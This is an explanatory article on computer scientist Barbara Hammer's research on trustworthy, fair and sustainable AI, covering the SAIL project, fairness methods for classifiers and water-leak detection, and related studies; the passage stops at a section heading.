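# Barbara Hammer on fairness, sustainability and trustworthy intelligent systems

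## Barbara Hammer and what she means by trustworthy AI

Barbara Hammer is a computer scientist and mathematician who holds the chair of machine learning at Bielefeld University in Germany. According to *Prof. Barbara Hammer*, a profile on the site of the German research training group RTG CAUSE, she received a diploma in mathematics from Osnabrück in 1995 and a doctorate in computer science there in 1999. Her dissertation was on recurrent neural networks, which process a sequence step by step and carry information forward. She completed her habilitation, the qualification German universities traditionally expect of professors, in 2003 with work on the mathematics of neural networks. She was professor of theoretical computer science at Clausthal from 2004 until she moved to Bielefeld in 2010. There she later headed Data-NInJA, a graduate school on trustworthy AI that began in 2021. In 2023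 she received the first fellowship of the Lamarr Institute, a publicly funded AI research centre. The fellowship is worth up to 600,000 euros and supports work on climate change and drinking water, according to Bielefeld University's *New AI Fellowship goes to computer scientist Barbara Hammer*. Water is also the subject of Water-Futures, a project the European Research Council is funding from 2021 to 2027. It aims partly to develop explainable models that help people run urban water systems as conditions change, according to Bielefeld University's *Current Research Projects*.

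The full titles of the graduate school and the fellowship both include the words "trustworthy AI". Hammer uses the term for a set of requirements that varies from text to text. These requirements are hard to understand without a few basic ideas, so those come first.

### Models, training data, bias and group fairness

A model, in machine learning, is a function. It takes a description of a case, say a loan applicant's income and debts, and returns an answer, such as "will repay" or "will default". Nobody writes the rule by hand. Developers collect past cases with known answers, which are the training data, and an algorithm adjusts the function's internal numbers until its answers come close to the known ones. Störck, Hinder and colleagues (2024), in *FairGLVQ*, a paper that Hammer co-wrote, give the usual formula. For n past cases with descriptions x₁ to xₙ and right answers y₁ to yₙ, training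 looks for the model h with the smallest average loss:

L = (1/n) × [ℓ(h(x₁), y₁) + … + ℓ(h(xₙ), yₙ)]

The symbol ℓ stands for the penalty on a single answer. In the simplest version, the penalty is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one, so L is the share of mistakes.

That formula doesn't take into account who bears the mistakes. Suppose a bank's model gets 80 of 1,000 applicants wrong, so L is 0.08, and 100 of the applicants belong to a minority. If 50 of the mistakes fall on the minority, the model is wrong about half of them and about one in thirty of everyone else, but L is still 0.08. Bias here means a systematic difference of this kind, where the model works worse for some people, or decides against them more often, because of who they are.

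The absence of bias can be defined in two broad ways, as individual fairness or as group fairness. Artelt and Hammer (2022), in *Explain it in the Same Way!*, describe individual fairness as similar treatment for similar individuals, and note that the hard part is defining "similar". Group fairness concerns protected groups, whose members share an attribute such as sex or race, and holds when the model's output does not depend on that attribute. Artelt and Hammer concentrate on group fairness, as do Störck and colleagues.

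There is more than one way to measure fairness. Statistical parity requires that every group get the same share of favourable decisions. Equal opportunity requires only that people who deserve a favourable decision get one equally often in each group. Suppose 60 per cent of one group and 40 per cent of another would repay a loan, and a bank approves exactly those people. The bank satisfies equal opportunity, because every good borrower gets a loan, but it violates statistical parity, because the approval rates differ by 20 percentage points. It could achieve parity only by refusing good borrowers or accepting bad ones. Störck and colleagues make the two general points this example illustrates, that measures of fairness can be incompatible and that fairness usually reduces accuracy somewhat. They add that a model can satisfy some of the measures in settings that are still discriminatory. For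 example, a bank that approved 30 per cent of men on their merits and 30 per cent of women by lottery would satisfy statistical parity. So somebody has to choose a measure, and they need to know the setting to choose well.

### Four threats and the requirements they lead to

*Sustainability and Trust for Artificial Intelligence Technologies*, a strategy paper by Hammer, van der Aalst and colleagues, is the fullest early statement of what trustworthy AI requires. It is undated, but its market figures and rankings are from 2020. Hammer wrote it with seven other professors from North Rhine-Westphalia, whose fields range from robotics and process mining to systems security and social psychology. The state's Ministry of Culture and Science helped fund it, and the minister wrote the foreword. Most of its 23 pages advertise research and start-ups in the state, and only about one page discusses trust.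 It is best read as a programme, and readers cannot tell which of the eight authors wrote which sentence.

The first threat in that passage is that models often behave as black boxes, meaning people can see what goes in and what comes out, but not why. Hammer and colleagues connect this with unexpected behaviour where human and machine perception differ. The standard illustration is the adversarial example, an input changed too slightly for a person to care but enough to change the model's answer. Systems therefore need both safety, which means doing no harm when surprising inputs occur by accident, and security, which means withstanding such inputs when somebody produces them on purpose.

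The next requirement is privacy, which applies to the finished model as well as the database behind it. Developers train models on real records, and a model can retain enough of them for an outsider to extract sensitive information from it.

The third threat is bias, and the corresponding requirement is fairness. The authors blame bias on spurious correlations, which are patterns that hold in the data without a causal link. If loan officers once turned down most applicants from one district, an address there predicts refusal in the records, even though living there doesn't cause anyone to default. A model that learns from those records will keep refusing people from the district, and if most members of an ethnic group live there, it will put that group at a disadvantage.

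The last threat lies outside the model. AI is so widespread, the authors argue, that it changes how a society communicates and makes decisions. They say it will irreversibly alter working environments, which will "deeply challenge policy and legislation". In response, they argue that AI systems should support people "rather than incapacitating them". A developer can measure the error rate on a test set in an afternoon, but finding out whether nurses or machine operators are more capable with a system than without it requires watching them use it, probably for a long time.

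Hammer and colleagues list the threats and then, in a single sentence, call for security, safety, privacy, fairness and support for people, without tying each threat to one requirement. Transparency is missing from that sentence, which is odd because the black box comes first in the list of threats. It does appear elsewhere in the paper, where explanations and safety guarantees are among the "fundamental demands of a sustainable AI", and Data-NInJA's purpose is to make AI methods robust, easier to integrate, transparent and safe.

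### How the list changes

Transparency becomes more prominent in the later texts. Artelt and Hammer open their 2022 paper by calling transparency and fairness "essential building blocks" of trustworthy decision-making systems. By transparency they mostly mean explanations for the person affected, such as telling a rejected loan applicant that they would have been approved with 500 dollars more monthly income and one fewer credit card. The paper combines transparency with fairness by presenting a method for making such explanations equally demanding for different groups.

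*Fairness in KI-Systemen* (Strotherm, Müller and colleagues, 2023), a German introduction for readers without a technical background, co-written by Hammer, gives fairness a similar weight. It describes fairness as an established criterion for judging AI systems, especially in Europe, and concludes that anyone introducing a system that affects people has to deal with it. A year later, Störck and colleagues wrote that fairness alone is insufficient for modern socio-technical systems, meaning technical systems taken together with the people and settings around them. They write that a model must also allow for explainability and transparency to count as trustworthy in the European sense, and they mention technical requirements such as coping with scarce data or with data that arrives in a continuous stream.

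All of these are joint papers. Hammer's own words come from a Bielefeld University press release, *DataNinja presents innovations for trustworthy AI*, from June 2024, when Data-NInJA held its final conference. The ministry had put five million euros into the school, and 18 doctoral students from nine universities had worked in it. Hammer says that the research shows AI systems can be "transparent and robust" as well as powerful. She describes three of the projects as examples of making systems more robust, transparent and "ethically justifiable": a tool for transparent purchase recommendations in online shops, software for building image data sets and testing algorithms on them, and wearable medical sensors, including an insole and a self-adapting exoskeleton. The press release contains no measurements, so it is evidence of the qualities she values, but not of how far the projects achieved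 them. "Ethically justifiable" is the vaguest entry on any of her lists, and could include fairness and privacy or something else.

In its description of SAIL, the research network Hammer coordinated from 2022, Bielefeld University calls for AI that is transparent, safe, robust and resource-saving and that allows for human agency, which is people's ability to decide and act for themselves. Human agency is similar to the strategy paper's support for people. Saving resources is new, while privacy and fairness, both prominent in 2020, are not mentioned by name.

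Not every difference between these texts reflects a change of mind. A paper about fair classifiers naturally starts from fairness, and a project about long-term use starts from what lasts. The move towards transparency looks more like a real change, since it recurs in texts with different co-authors and purposes. None of these texts formally defines trustworthy AI. Artelt and Hammer define group fairness of explanations with an equation that anyone with the data can check, but the texts give no threshold for trustworthiness and no rule for weighing one requirement against another.

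Such a rule would be useful because the requirements can conflict. Artelt and Hammer encounter a conflict between transparency and privacy in their own work. One simple way to give a rejected applicant a realistic target is to pick the most similar case in the training data that got a favourable decision. The target is then sure to be plausible, because somebody was in that position, but it may expose that person's data. They point out the problem and still use the method in their experiments, which is reasonable in a research paper but might not be in a bank.

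In December 2025 Hammer gave a lecture in Dortmund on when to trust an AI explanation. RC Trust's announcement, *Trustworthy AI explanations unveiled* (2025), notes that despite the rapid growth of explanation methods, it remains unclear what information their results provide. If so, adding an explanation to a black box does not by itself make the system transparent.

A trustworthy system also does not guarantee that people will trust it, or trust it to the right degree. *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (Visser, Peters and colleagues, 2023), a survey that Hammer co-wrote with psychologists, treats trust and distrust as attitudes of the user and examines how they relate to appropriate reliance. According to Bielefeld University, a companion project in her group, called "healthy distrust", aimed for a critical attitude that keeps people from either trusting a system blindly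 or refusing to use it. On this view, more trust is not always better, because people should rely on a system only when it deserves it.

### Comparison with the European requirements

Störck and colleagues take the label "trustworthy artificial intelligence" expressly from the European Union, so the EU's own list is the natural yardstick. The EU means systems that are lawful, ethical and robust, as an interviewee explains in Cyber Valley's *Whoever develops AI systems has great power*. An expert group that the European Commission had appointed spelled this out in its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* of April 2019, with seven requirements:

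- human agency and oversight
- technical robustness and safety
- privacy and data governance
- transparency
- diversity, non-discrimination and fairness
- societal and environmental well-being
- accountability

Together, Hammer's lists cover six of the EU's seven requirements in some form, though some match only loosely. The EU pairs human agency with oversight, meaning that a person can monitor the system and step in, whereas the strategy paper calls only for systems that support people. The environment comes into her lists with SAIL's demand to save resources.

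Accountability, which in the guidelines covers audits, the reporting of harm and redress for those who suffer it, has no counterpart among the strategy paper's requirements. The closest the paper comes is a catalogue of tests for certifying AI, which a team at the Fraunhofer institute IAIS was developing with the participation of Germany's federal office for information security. Such testing is a form of audit, but Hammer and colleagues present the catalogue as one of the state's projects and do not add it to their requirements. An applicant can learn from an explanation what to change, but that doesn't make anyone answer for a wrong decision.

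Störck and colleagues also describe the European idea of trustworthy AI as "codified" in the EU's AI Act. This slightly overstates the case, because the Act imposes binding duties on certain systems, mainly high-risk ones, but mentions the seven requirements in its preamble as non-binding principles. The Act has been taking effect in stages since 2024, according to Science Media Center Germany's *KI-Regulierung und deutsche Umsetzung des AI Act*. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment in force since that month postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028.

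### What Hammer says in her own name

Hammer's personal statements are mostly about how people should build and introduce AI systems. When SAIL began, she told the German science news service idw that developers must consider the limits of AI systems from the start, and their effects on society along with their technical properties. In an interview, she said that the needs of people and of society often come to light only once a system is on the market (Metzen 2023, *Smart systems must become sustainable and safe*). She also said that before AI enters everyday life in medicine or transport, "we must understand how these systems handle the unknown" (Nienhaus 2025, *Humans and Machines Learn Differently*).

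Hammer's views about risk are fairly definite and concern systems already in use or soon to be. In the 2023 interview she does not discuss legislation or the possibility of an AI catastrophe, but this is not evidence of a position on either. The strategy paper's remark about policy and legislation identifies a difficulty but does not propose a law.

Hammer made her most general statement as SAIL drew to a close in 2026. "AI should contribute to solving societal problems, not exacerbate them," she says in Paderborn University's announcement *SAIL demonstrates that AI can be sustainable and responsible*, where she also calls sustainable thinking a matter of social responsibility. It is her deputy, Axel-Cyrille Ngonga Ngomo, a computer scientist at Paderborn and a co-author of the strategy paper, who explicitly links sustainability to trust in the announcement, describing sustainable AI as a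 precondition for lasting acceptance and trustworthiness.

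## The SAIL project: designing AI for its whole period of use

SAIL stands for "SustAInable Life-cycle of Intelligent Socio-Technical Systems". The project started from the premise that researchers and developers put most of their effort into launching an AI system, while many failures appear only once people use it. According to Paderborn University's project record, *SAIL*, current systems "mainly target the introduction phase", when developers train a model on given examples and adapt it to its task. SAIL was to look at the whole life-cycle, from design and training through years of use to replacement.

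Hammer described the problem in similar terms in 2022. Paderborn University's *Making artificial intelligence sustainable* quotes her as saying that during operation "new situations continually arise that cause the AI controlling the system to stumble". The German original, Bielefeld University's *Künstliche Intelligenz nachhaltig machen* (2022), uses a blunter verb, "scheitert" ("fails"). Paderborn University reported that at the project's kick-off in March 2023 she listed faulty systems, exhausted resources and cognitive strain as current difficulties.

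### The care bed

Her clearest example, from the September 2023 interview with Metzen, is a smart care bed that takes voice commands. Speech recognition works less well for people with Alzheimer's disease, so the bed will often not respond to them.

Hammer doesn't explain the cause, but it is easy to see how such a bed could reach the market. Suppose a manufacturer tests it on 100 people, five of whom have Alzheimer's. The bed responds correctly to 94 of the other 95 and to one of the five, so it scores 95 per cent. A nursing home then buys it for a ward where everyone has Alzheimer's, and it responds correctly to one resident in five. The bed works as it did in the test, but its users are different from the people who tested it, and they may also be the least able to find another way of raising the backrest.

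By then the home has paid for the bed and trained its staff. Ngonga Ngomo, Hammer's deputy, said in the 2022 announcement that when developers introduce a system, they should therefore build in the flexibility it will need later. For the bed, that might mean letting carers record a resident's own way of giving commands.

Hammer also mentions care robots that work well technically but that patients do not accept. Better recordings would not solve this problem, which a developer could discover only by asking patients or watching them.

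### Two meanings of "sustainable"

In the same interview, Hammer uses "sustainable" in two senses. The first is that a system keeps working over its whole life-cycle and serves the needs of society. This includes what she calls co-construction, meaning that the system must interact sensibly with the patients, carers, factory workers or planners around it. The second sense, closer to the everyday one, is that AI should manage without huge amounts of data and use as little energy as possible.

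The two can conflict. Retraining a model every week may keep it accurate for years, but it uses a lot of electricity. A small model that nobody updates uses little, but may be useless after a change of product. Learning from little data would help with both, because a system could then adapt to a new situation quickly and with less electricity. The 2022 announcement lists this as a task for SAIL's computer scientists, along with building in prior knowledge of the field of use. SAIL's engineers were to work on incorporating the laws of physics, so that a model need not learn them from examples.

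### Three research pillars and two test areas

The project divided its basic research into three "pillars", which DICE's *SAIL*, a page by a data science group at Paderborn, sets out briefly.

One pillar dealt with how people and AI systems evaluate and coordinate errors and goals. If a quality-control system rejects a part that an experienced worker would pass, the remedy depends on whether one of them is mistaken or the worker is trying to avoid waste while the system is set to let no faulty part through.

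Another pillar examined mature systems for unwanted long-term functional, cognitive or societal effects. One example is a Paderborn subproject on manual workplaces. Engineers usually optimise such a workplace when they design it, and so ignore that workers get better at the job. The subproject proposed Bayesian optimisation, which uses the results so far to choose the next setting to try, and planned to weight recent data against older data so that the workplace could change along with the worker.

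The remaining pillar was efficiency, which covered energy, time and storage as well as the mental effort a system requires of its users. By that standard, a program that runs on a cheap laptop is inefficient if a nurse has to double-check every answer.

SAIL tested its ideas in industrial workplaces and in healthcare. Hammer said the project chose these fields because people in both work with the same systems for a long time, which makes effects of the whole life-cycle visible, and because the fields differ in maturity. Industry has used AI for years, while healthcare is only beginning to. A factory that starts making customised products needs models that stay reliable when there is less data and the data keeps changing. In healthcare, the main difficulty is that systems work in the laboratory but not consistently outside it, as the care bed illustrates.

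### Partners and money

Four institutions in the region of East Westphalia-Lippe ran SAIL from 1 August 2022 to 31 July 2026: Bielefeld University, Paderborn University, Bielefeld University of Applied Sciences (HSBI) and the OWL University of Applied Sciences and Arts (TH OWL). The researchers came from computer science, engineering, the social sciences and the humanities. The launch announcement gave their number as about 90, while *Research in Focus*, a closing summary from Paderborn's Heinz Nixdorf Institute, gave it as around 80.

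The sources differ on SAIL's funding. According to the 2022 announcement, the state of North Rhine-Westphalia would provide up to 14.8 million euros, and the closing summary gives 14.78 million. Paderborn University's *SustAInable Life-cycle of Intelligent Socio-Technical Systems (SAIL) network* lists a "total funding volume" of 16.40 million, including 5.5 million for Paderborn. It names the state ministry as the only sponsor, without explaining the extra 1.62 million. The larger figure may include overheads or the universities' own contributions, but that is a guess. For the state's grant, 14.78 million is the safer figure because it agrees with the state's original commitment.

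### Cheaper training

The network had produced more than 270 publications by its own count when it closed. Some of the work most relevant to saving resources comes from Hammer's group and concerns a basic resource requirement of training neural networks.

Training adjusts a model's internal numbers, called weights, in many small steps. At each step, the algorithm uses a small batch of examples to work out which way to change the weights to reduce the loss, then moves them in that direction. How far they move depends on the step size, or learning rate. If it is too small, training takes very long, and if it is too large, the weights overshoot and the loss may rise. Developers often find a good learning rate by training the network repeatedly with different values and keeping the best result, which wastes the computation spent on the other runs.

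A line search chooses the step size during training instead. It tries a step, measures the loss and accepts the step only if the loss has fallen far enough. The usual test, the Armijo criterion, is:

f(w + ηd) ≤ f(w) − c × η × ‖∇f(w)‖²

Here w stands for the current weights, d for the direction of the step, η for the step size and f for the loss on the current batch. The term ‖∇f(w)‖ measures how steeply the loss changes at w, and c is a constant between 0 and 1. The loss has to fall more when the step is longer or the slope is steeper. If it falls too little, the algorithm shortens the step by a tenth and tries again.

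This has two drawbacks. An unusual batch can fail the test and shrink a step size that suits nearly all the others, and the trial steps add about 30 per cent to the computation. *No learning rates needed* (Kenneweg, Kenneweg and colleagues, 2024) presents a method, SaLSa, meant to fix both. SaLSa applies the test to running averages of the fall in loss and of the slope, so that a single odd batch has little effect. It also searches only about every tenth step while the step size is stable, which cuts the extra computation to about 3 per cent on longer runs.

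The group, which included Hammer, tested SaLSa on four language tasks and three image datasets, with five training runs for each. Combined with Adam, a standard training algorithm, it reached an average accuracy of 83.8 per cent, against 82.2 per cent for Adam with a tuned learning rate. Accuracy was almost five percentage points higher on a small set of paraphrases, but no higher on a set of question-answer pairs and slightly lower on film reviews. An earlier variant, described in *Improving Line Search Methods for Large Scale Neural Network Training* (Kenneweg, Kenneweg and Hammer, 2024), beat tuned Adam on two of the same four language tasks and did worse on the other two.

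SAIL helped fund both papers, but not the first in the series, *Faster Convergence for Transformer Fine-tuning with Line Search Methods* (Kenneweg, Galli and colleagues, 2024), which acknowledges funding from other federal and state programmes. That paper has the more striking result for anyone with little data. With only 500 training examples per task, line search raised average accuracy from 68.8 to 72.5 per cent.

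How much energy this saves depends on what the developer would have done otherwise. A run with SaLSa uses about 3 per cent more computing than a run without it. A developer who would have tried five learning rates therefore needs 1.03 runs' worth of computing instead of five, a saving of nearly 80 per cent. If the developer already knows a good learning rate, SaLSa only adds the extra 3 per cent. The second case is common with well-known models, and the SaLSa paper itself took Adam's learning rate for the language tasks from an earlier publication. The paper reports about 65 days of experiments on one graphics processor, but no energy measurements. The language models it used, BERT and GPT-2, date from 2018 and 2019 and are tiny by current standards, so any saving on today's largest models is unproven.

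### Mislabelled blood samples

The closing accounts present detecting mislabelled blood samples as a leading example of what SAIL achieved for patients. *Analyte Importance Analysis in Machine Learning-Based Detection of Wrong-Blood-in-Tube Errors* (Sürmeli, Staritzbichler and colleagues, 2025), a study by researchers from TH OWL and Bielefeld's university hospital, shows the progress made on this problem.

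The error occurs when the blood in a tube is not from the patient named on the label. Estimates start at about one sample in 1,000, but the true rate is probably higher because many cases go unnoticed. The study used 799,721 samples from a hospital in Detmold. For each patient, the researchers computed the difference in each of nine values, such as haemoglobin, between two consecutive blood counts taken no more than 30 days apart. They created artificial errors by swapping samples between patients on the same ward within the same 24 hours, until about half of the pairs were mismatched. A random forest, which combines the votes of many simple decision trees, learned to tell the mismatched pairs from the real ones.

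The most useful values were the average size of the red blood cells and how much that size varies. Both stay fairly stable in one person but differ between people, so a sudden jump suggests that the blood is somebody else's. The researchers kept back samples from the last 316 days for testing. On these, the model scored about 93 per cent on the F1 measure, an average of the share of errors it catches and the share of its alarms that are right. With only three values it still scored almost 90 per cent, which is useful because not every laboratory measures all nine.

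These scores come from data in which half the pairs are wrong, but errors are rare in real laboratories. Sürmeli and colleagues therefore estimated how the model would perform if one sample in 200 were mislabelled. If it used all nine values and were set to catch 80 per cent of the errors, only 17 per cent of its alarms would be correct. Among 10,000 samples, it would catch 40 of the 50 mislabelled ones and raise about 190 false alarms.

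The researchers acknowledge that this may not be good enough for clinical laboratories, since staff who see too many false alarms may start to ignore the real ones. They also note that other groups have reported better detection. The study offers a useful method, but it cannot show that patients are safer because all its errors were simulated and no laboratory staff worked with the model.

### People whom robots leave out

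SAIL's social scientists studied social exclusion, a kind of failure that an accuracy score doesn't measure. The kick-off programme included a talk on social inclusion and exclusion in settings with both people and machines. In the same line of research, Arlinghaus and Maier (2024), in *Feeling Socially Excluded When Working With Robots*, start from the idea that work meets social needs as well as providing a wage, and ask what happens to those needs when robot colleagues leave someone out.

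In *Beyond Attention*, Arlinghaus, Ashok and colleagues (2025) tested this with 35 international students in Kaiserslautern. Groups of five did a practice job interview in German with Ameca, a humanoid robot. The robot asked eight questions, and a program that controlled its gaze determined whom it addressed. The researchers measured exclusion as 1 minus a person's share of all the questions and responses, so an equal share in a group of five gives 0.8.

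Feelings of exclusion rose more sharply above a score of about 0.89. A person with that score gets about 11 per cent of the robot's attention, roughly half a fair share. Students who felt ignored also reported that their psychological needs were less well met.

Who was left out depended mostly on where people stood, and those in the fifth position fared worst. Gender, age, height and command of German had no significant effect on their own. Arlinghaus and colleagues find that encouraging, but a sample of 35 people is large enough to detect only large effects, and a further analysis suggested that gender did matter in combination with age and with position. As a simple fix, they propose that the robot always turn to whoever has had the least attention so far, but they did not test this in the study.

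A larger experiment with 117 participants compared human and robot colleagues in a manufacturing setting. Being ignored hurt most when the colleague was human, less when it was a humanoid robot, and least when it was an industrial robot, according to Bielefeld University's *Artikel zu asymmetrischen Teamdynamiken in der Mensch-Roboter Kollaboration erschienen* (2026). Participants tended to take exclusion by a person as dislike and exclusion by a robot as a programming fault. The more human a colleague seemed, the stronger the effect was in both directions, so humanlike robots may also bring some social friction to a factory.

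### How to judge the results

The 270 publications show that the network was productive. DICE alone lists about 60 papers under SAIL, most of them on knowledge graphs, which are databases that store facts as links between things. Many of these papers may be good, but their number is not evidence that any AI system now lasts longer or uses less power.

The closing statements come from people who took part. Paderborn University reports that those involved drew a positive conclusion, and describes the research as having "direct benefits for society and the economy". It gives the blood samples as one example, but the Sürmeli study does not support a claim that strong. At the closing conference in Bielefeld on 7 May 2026, Carsten Röcker, who led the project at TH OWL, praised how well established interdisciplinary AI research had become in the region and how many young researchers had started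 careers there (inIT, *SAIL Closing Conference*, 2026). His remarks are easier to accept because the network could observe both developments directly.

None of these closing accounts cites an outside evaluation. Reviewers examined the plan for SAIL before the project began, when the state received 19 draft proposals for its funding programme. The accounts also contain no measured energy saving, although a vice president of TH OWL said in 2022 that the systems SAIL was developing "consume less energy than current systems". Some of the later work does aim to reduce energy use. For instance, one poster at the conference dealt with assistants for Parkinson's care that run on local machines, using quantisation, which stores a model's numbers less precisely to save memory and computing.

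SAIL was also limited by its four-year length. A hospital bed or a production line may stay in use for ten years or more, so the project could not have followed one through its whole period of use, however good the work was.

### After July 2026

The funding has ended, but the partners have kept several joint structures. They have launched the KI-Akademie OWL, where the four universities pool their AI expertise. They also belong to the ELLIS Unit NRW, part of a European network for AI research. It is one of seven new units in Europe and the first to bring together the AI research of an entire German state. The Joint Artificial Intelligence Institute, which used to link only Bielefeld and Paderborn, now also includes HSBI and TH OWL and gives the four a permanent base for joint work.

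## Making predictions and explanations fair between groups

Between 2022 and 2024, Hammer's group published three methods for treating protected groups more equally, all using small, simple models. One adjusts a leak detector for water pipes, another builds fairness into the training of a classifier, and the third changes a model's explanations without changing the model. In each of them, greater equality has a drawback, though it doesn't always affect the same people.

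### Leaks in a water network

A water utility that finds leaks reliably in one district and misses them in another gives its customers unequal service. Strotherm and Hammer (2024) wrote in *Fairness-Enhancing Ensemble Classification in Water Distribution Networks* that they knew of no earlier work on fairness in this field. Their paper, funded by Water-Futures, first appeared in conference proceedings in 2023.

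Strotherm and Hammer first had to decide who the protected groups were, since pressure readings contain nothing about a customer's sex or ethnicity. In a model of a water network, pipes meet at nodes, and each node supplies a set of consumers. They therefore treat parts of the network, each made up of several nodes, as the groups. A case belongs to group k if there is a leak in part k. The groups are purely geographical. Differences in leak detection between groups would matter socially if the part with the worst detection were also the poorest part of town.

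They use two measures of fairness, which they extend from two groups to any number:

disparate impact score = lowest P(Ŷ = 1 | Sₖ = 1) ÷ highest P(Ŷ = 1 | Sₖ = 1)

equal opportunity gap = highest P(Ŷ = 1 | Sₖ = 1, Y = 1) − lowest P(Ŷ = 1 | Sₖ = 1, Y = 1)

Ŷ = 1 means that the model makes a positive prediction, Y = 1 means that the case is actually positive, and Sₖ = 1 means that the case belongs to group k. The score measures statistical parity, and the gap measures equal opportunity. "Disparate impact" is a legal term for a rule that looks neutral but disadvantages one group, as opposed to deliberate unequal treatment.

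Every case in a group involves a real leak, so the criticism that the disparate impact score ignores whether predictions are right does not apply here. For the same reason, both measures depend only on the detection rate in each part of the network, and anyone who knows the highest rate can calculate one from the other.

The detector uses pressure sensors at a few nodes, which in this study took readings every ten minutes. For each sensor, a linear regression (a weighted sum fitted to past data) predicts the pressure from recent average readings at the other sensors. Strotherm and Hammer fitted the regressions to data without leaks, so the predictions describe an intact network. The residual is the difference between the measured and predicted pressure, ignoring its sign. The detector reports a leak as soon as any sensor's residual exceeds the threshold set for that sensor.

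The researchers tested on Hanoi, a small benchmark network with 32 nodes and 34 pipes, which they divided into three parts and equipped with three sensors. They simulated leaks of 5, 10 and 15 centimetres at every node and set the thresholds by hand to get close to the best accuracy. Accuracy was 0.6223 for the smallest leaks and 0.8837 for the largest, which cause a bigger drop in pressure.

Even with the 15 cm leaks, the detection rate ranged from 1.0 in the best-served part of the network to 0.6402 in the worst. The disparate impact score, which is the ratio of the lower rate to the higher, is therefore 0.6402, well below the common minimum of 0.8. The equal opportunity gap, which is the difference between the two rates, is 0.3598. A utility that looked only at the accuracy of 88 per cent would not notice that the detector misses more than a third of the leak readings in one part of the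 network.

### The price of more equal detection

To even out the rates, Strotherm and Hammer let an algorithm choose the thresholds and gave it a fairness condition as well as an accuracy goal. The condition uses covariance, a measure of whether two quantities tend to rise and fall together:

Covₖ = (1/n) × [(s₁ − s̄) × ŷ₁ + … + (sₙ − s̄) × ŷₙ]

For each reading, s is 1 if there is a leak in part k and 0 otherwise, s̄ is the average of these values, and ŷ is 1 if the detector raises the alarm. The covariance must stay between −c and c for every part. A part has a high covariance if its leaks trigger the alarm much more reliably than leaks elsewhere. A smaller c therefore pushes the thresholds towards more even detection. The algorithm needs the leak's location only during training. The finished detector uses pressure alone, so it can satisfy the legal ban on deliberate unequal treatment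 while reducing disparate impact.

An alarm is either on or off, so a tiny change in a threshold usually has no effect and gives the algorithm no information about which way to adjust it. To get around this, the researchers replaced the jump from 0 to 1 with a steep S-shaped curve during training. They also tried the reverse approach, maximising the disparate impact score while keeping accuracy within a chosen distance of its best value, which allowed finer adjustments.

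Reaching a score of about 0.8 lowered accuracy by roughly 0.03 to 0.05, or 30 to 50 more mistakes per 1,000 readings. This small drop could still matter, because accuracy treats a missed leak and a false alarm as equally bad, and a utility probably would not. Strotherm and Hammer plot only the score and the overall accuracy, so it is unclear whether the rates became more equal because the detector caught more leaks in the worst part or fewer in the best.

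Perfect equality came only with an accuracy of 0.5. For instance, a detector that always sounds the alarm treats every part alike but is right only when there is a leak. Equality and accuracy do not conflict in principle, though, since a detector that caught every leak without false alarms would be perfect on both.

Part of the conflict comes from the covariance condition. Suppose half of all readings come from leaks, spread evenly over the three parts. A flawless detector then has a covariance of 1/6 − (1/6 × 1/2) = 1/12, or about 0.083, with each part, because its alarms coincide with leaks. Any c below 0.083 rules that detector out, and a c of zero permits only detectors whose alarms are unrelated to leaks. Strotherm and Hammer attribute the sudden drop to 0.5 to how their optimiser handles tight bounds, but the covariance condition itself would also cause it.

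They leave the choice between fairness and accuracy to policy makers. That seems right, but policy makers would also need the detection rate for each part and the number of false alarms. A policy maker might ask whether a fourth sensor would help more than any change to the thresholds.

### Prototypes that mix the groups

Störck and colleagues take a different approach with FairGLVQ, which builds fairness into a classifier that people can inspect. It is based on generalised learning vector quantisation (GLVQ), which represents each class by a few labelled typical cases, called prototypes, and gives a new case the label of the nearest one. A bank's model might contain a prototype applicant with a steady income and few debts, labelled "will repay", which staff could show to a real applicant to explain a decision.

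Training moves the prototypes to reduce this quantity for each case:

μ = (d⁺ − d⁻) ÷ (d⁺ + d⁻)

Here d⁺ is the squared distance to the nearest prototype with the right label, and d⁻ is the squared distance to the nearest one with a wrong label. If d⁺ is 1 and d⁻ is 3, μ is −0.5. A negative μ means the model classifies the case correctly.

FairGLVQ gives each prototype a second label, which is the protected group most common among the cases closest to it. The new cost, added up over all cases, is:

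E = Φ(μ for the right answer) − C × Φ(μ for the protected group)

Φ is a fixed function that shapes the penalty, and C sets the weight given to fairness. Because of the minus sign, the loss rises when the nearest prototype predicts a person's group well. If nearly everyone around the "will repay" prototype is a man, that prototype predicts sex as well as repayment, and training tends to push it towards a more mixed region. The same principle applies to other models that divide the data into regions, such as decision trees, and does not depend on a particular measure of fairness.

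Deleting the protected attribute often fails because other features, such as an address, can reveal it. One established remedy, iterative null-space projection, finds the directions in the data that predict the attribute and removes them for every case. FairGLVQ instead works region by region, which should help when the attribute is tied to the right answer in only some of the data. Störck and colleagues designed one of their two synthetic data sets to have this property. In the results below, the parity gap is the difference between the groups' rates of positive predictions.

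| Method | Accuracy, harder set | Parity gap, harder set | Accuracy, easier set | Parity gap, easier set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLVQ without fairness | 0.99 | 0.65 | 0.99 | 0.23 |
| FairGLVQ | 0.76 | 0.12 | 0.88 | 0.03 |
| Null-space projection | 0.51 | 0.24 | 0.84 | 0.24 |
| Same answer for everyone | 0.51 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.00 |

FairGLVQ lost 23 percentage points of accuracy on the harder set and 11 on the easier one, far more than the leak detector lost in reaching 0.8. On the harder set, though, projection did no better than giving everyone the same answer. The gap of 0.12 is also uncertain, because its standard deviation over five test runs was 0.13.

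The advantage was smaller on real data. On COMPAS, a set of records about American defendants with race as the protected attribute, the two methods produced similar compromises. On Adult, census data with sex as the protected attribute, projection improved fairness only up to a point, after which its accuracy fell to that of a model that always gives the same answer. On this data set, FairGLVQ did better when the researchers required a high degree of fairness, although a stronger penalty did not always make the model fairer.

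A fairness method can change many people's decisions while lowering accuracy only slightly. Kaden, Engelsberger and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating the Bias in Data for Fairness*, offer an alternative to FairGLVQ that removes information about the protected attribute from the data before training. Removing information about gender from Portuguese school records lowered accuracy only from 63.7 to 60.7 per cent, but changed the predicted grade band for 56 per cent of the students. On diabetes data, with age as the suspected source of bias, accuracy fell further, from 76.7 to 71.2 per cent, but only 15 per cent of the predictions changed. Kaden and colleagues read the school result as a sign of heavy gender bias, but some of the changes may come from retraining a weak model, and they give no comparison that would separate the two causes.

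The idea of balanced local regions also appears in *FairGB*, a method presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026. The method divides the data into small regions of similar cases and keeps the protected groups balanced within each.

### Explanations that ask more of one group

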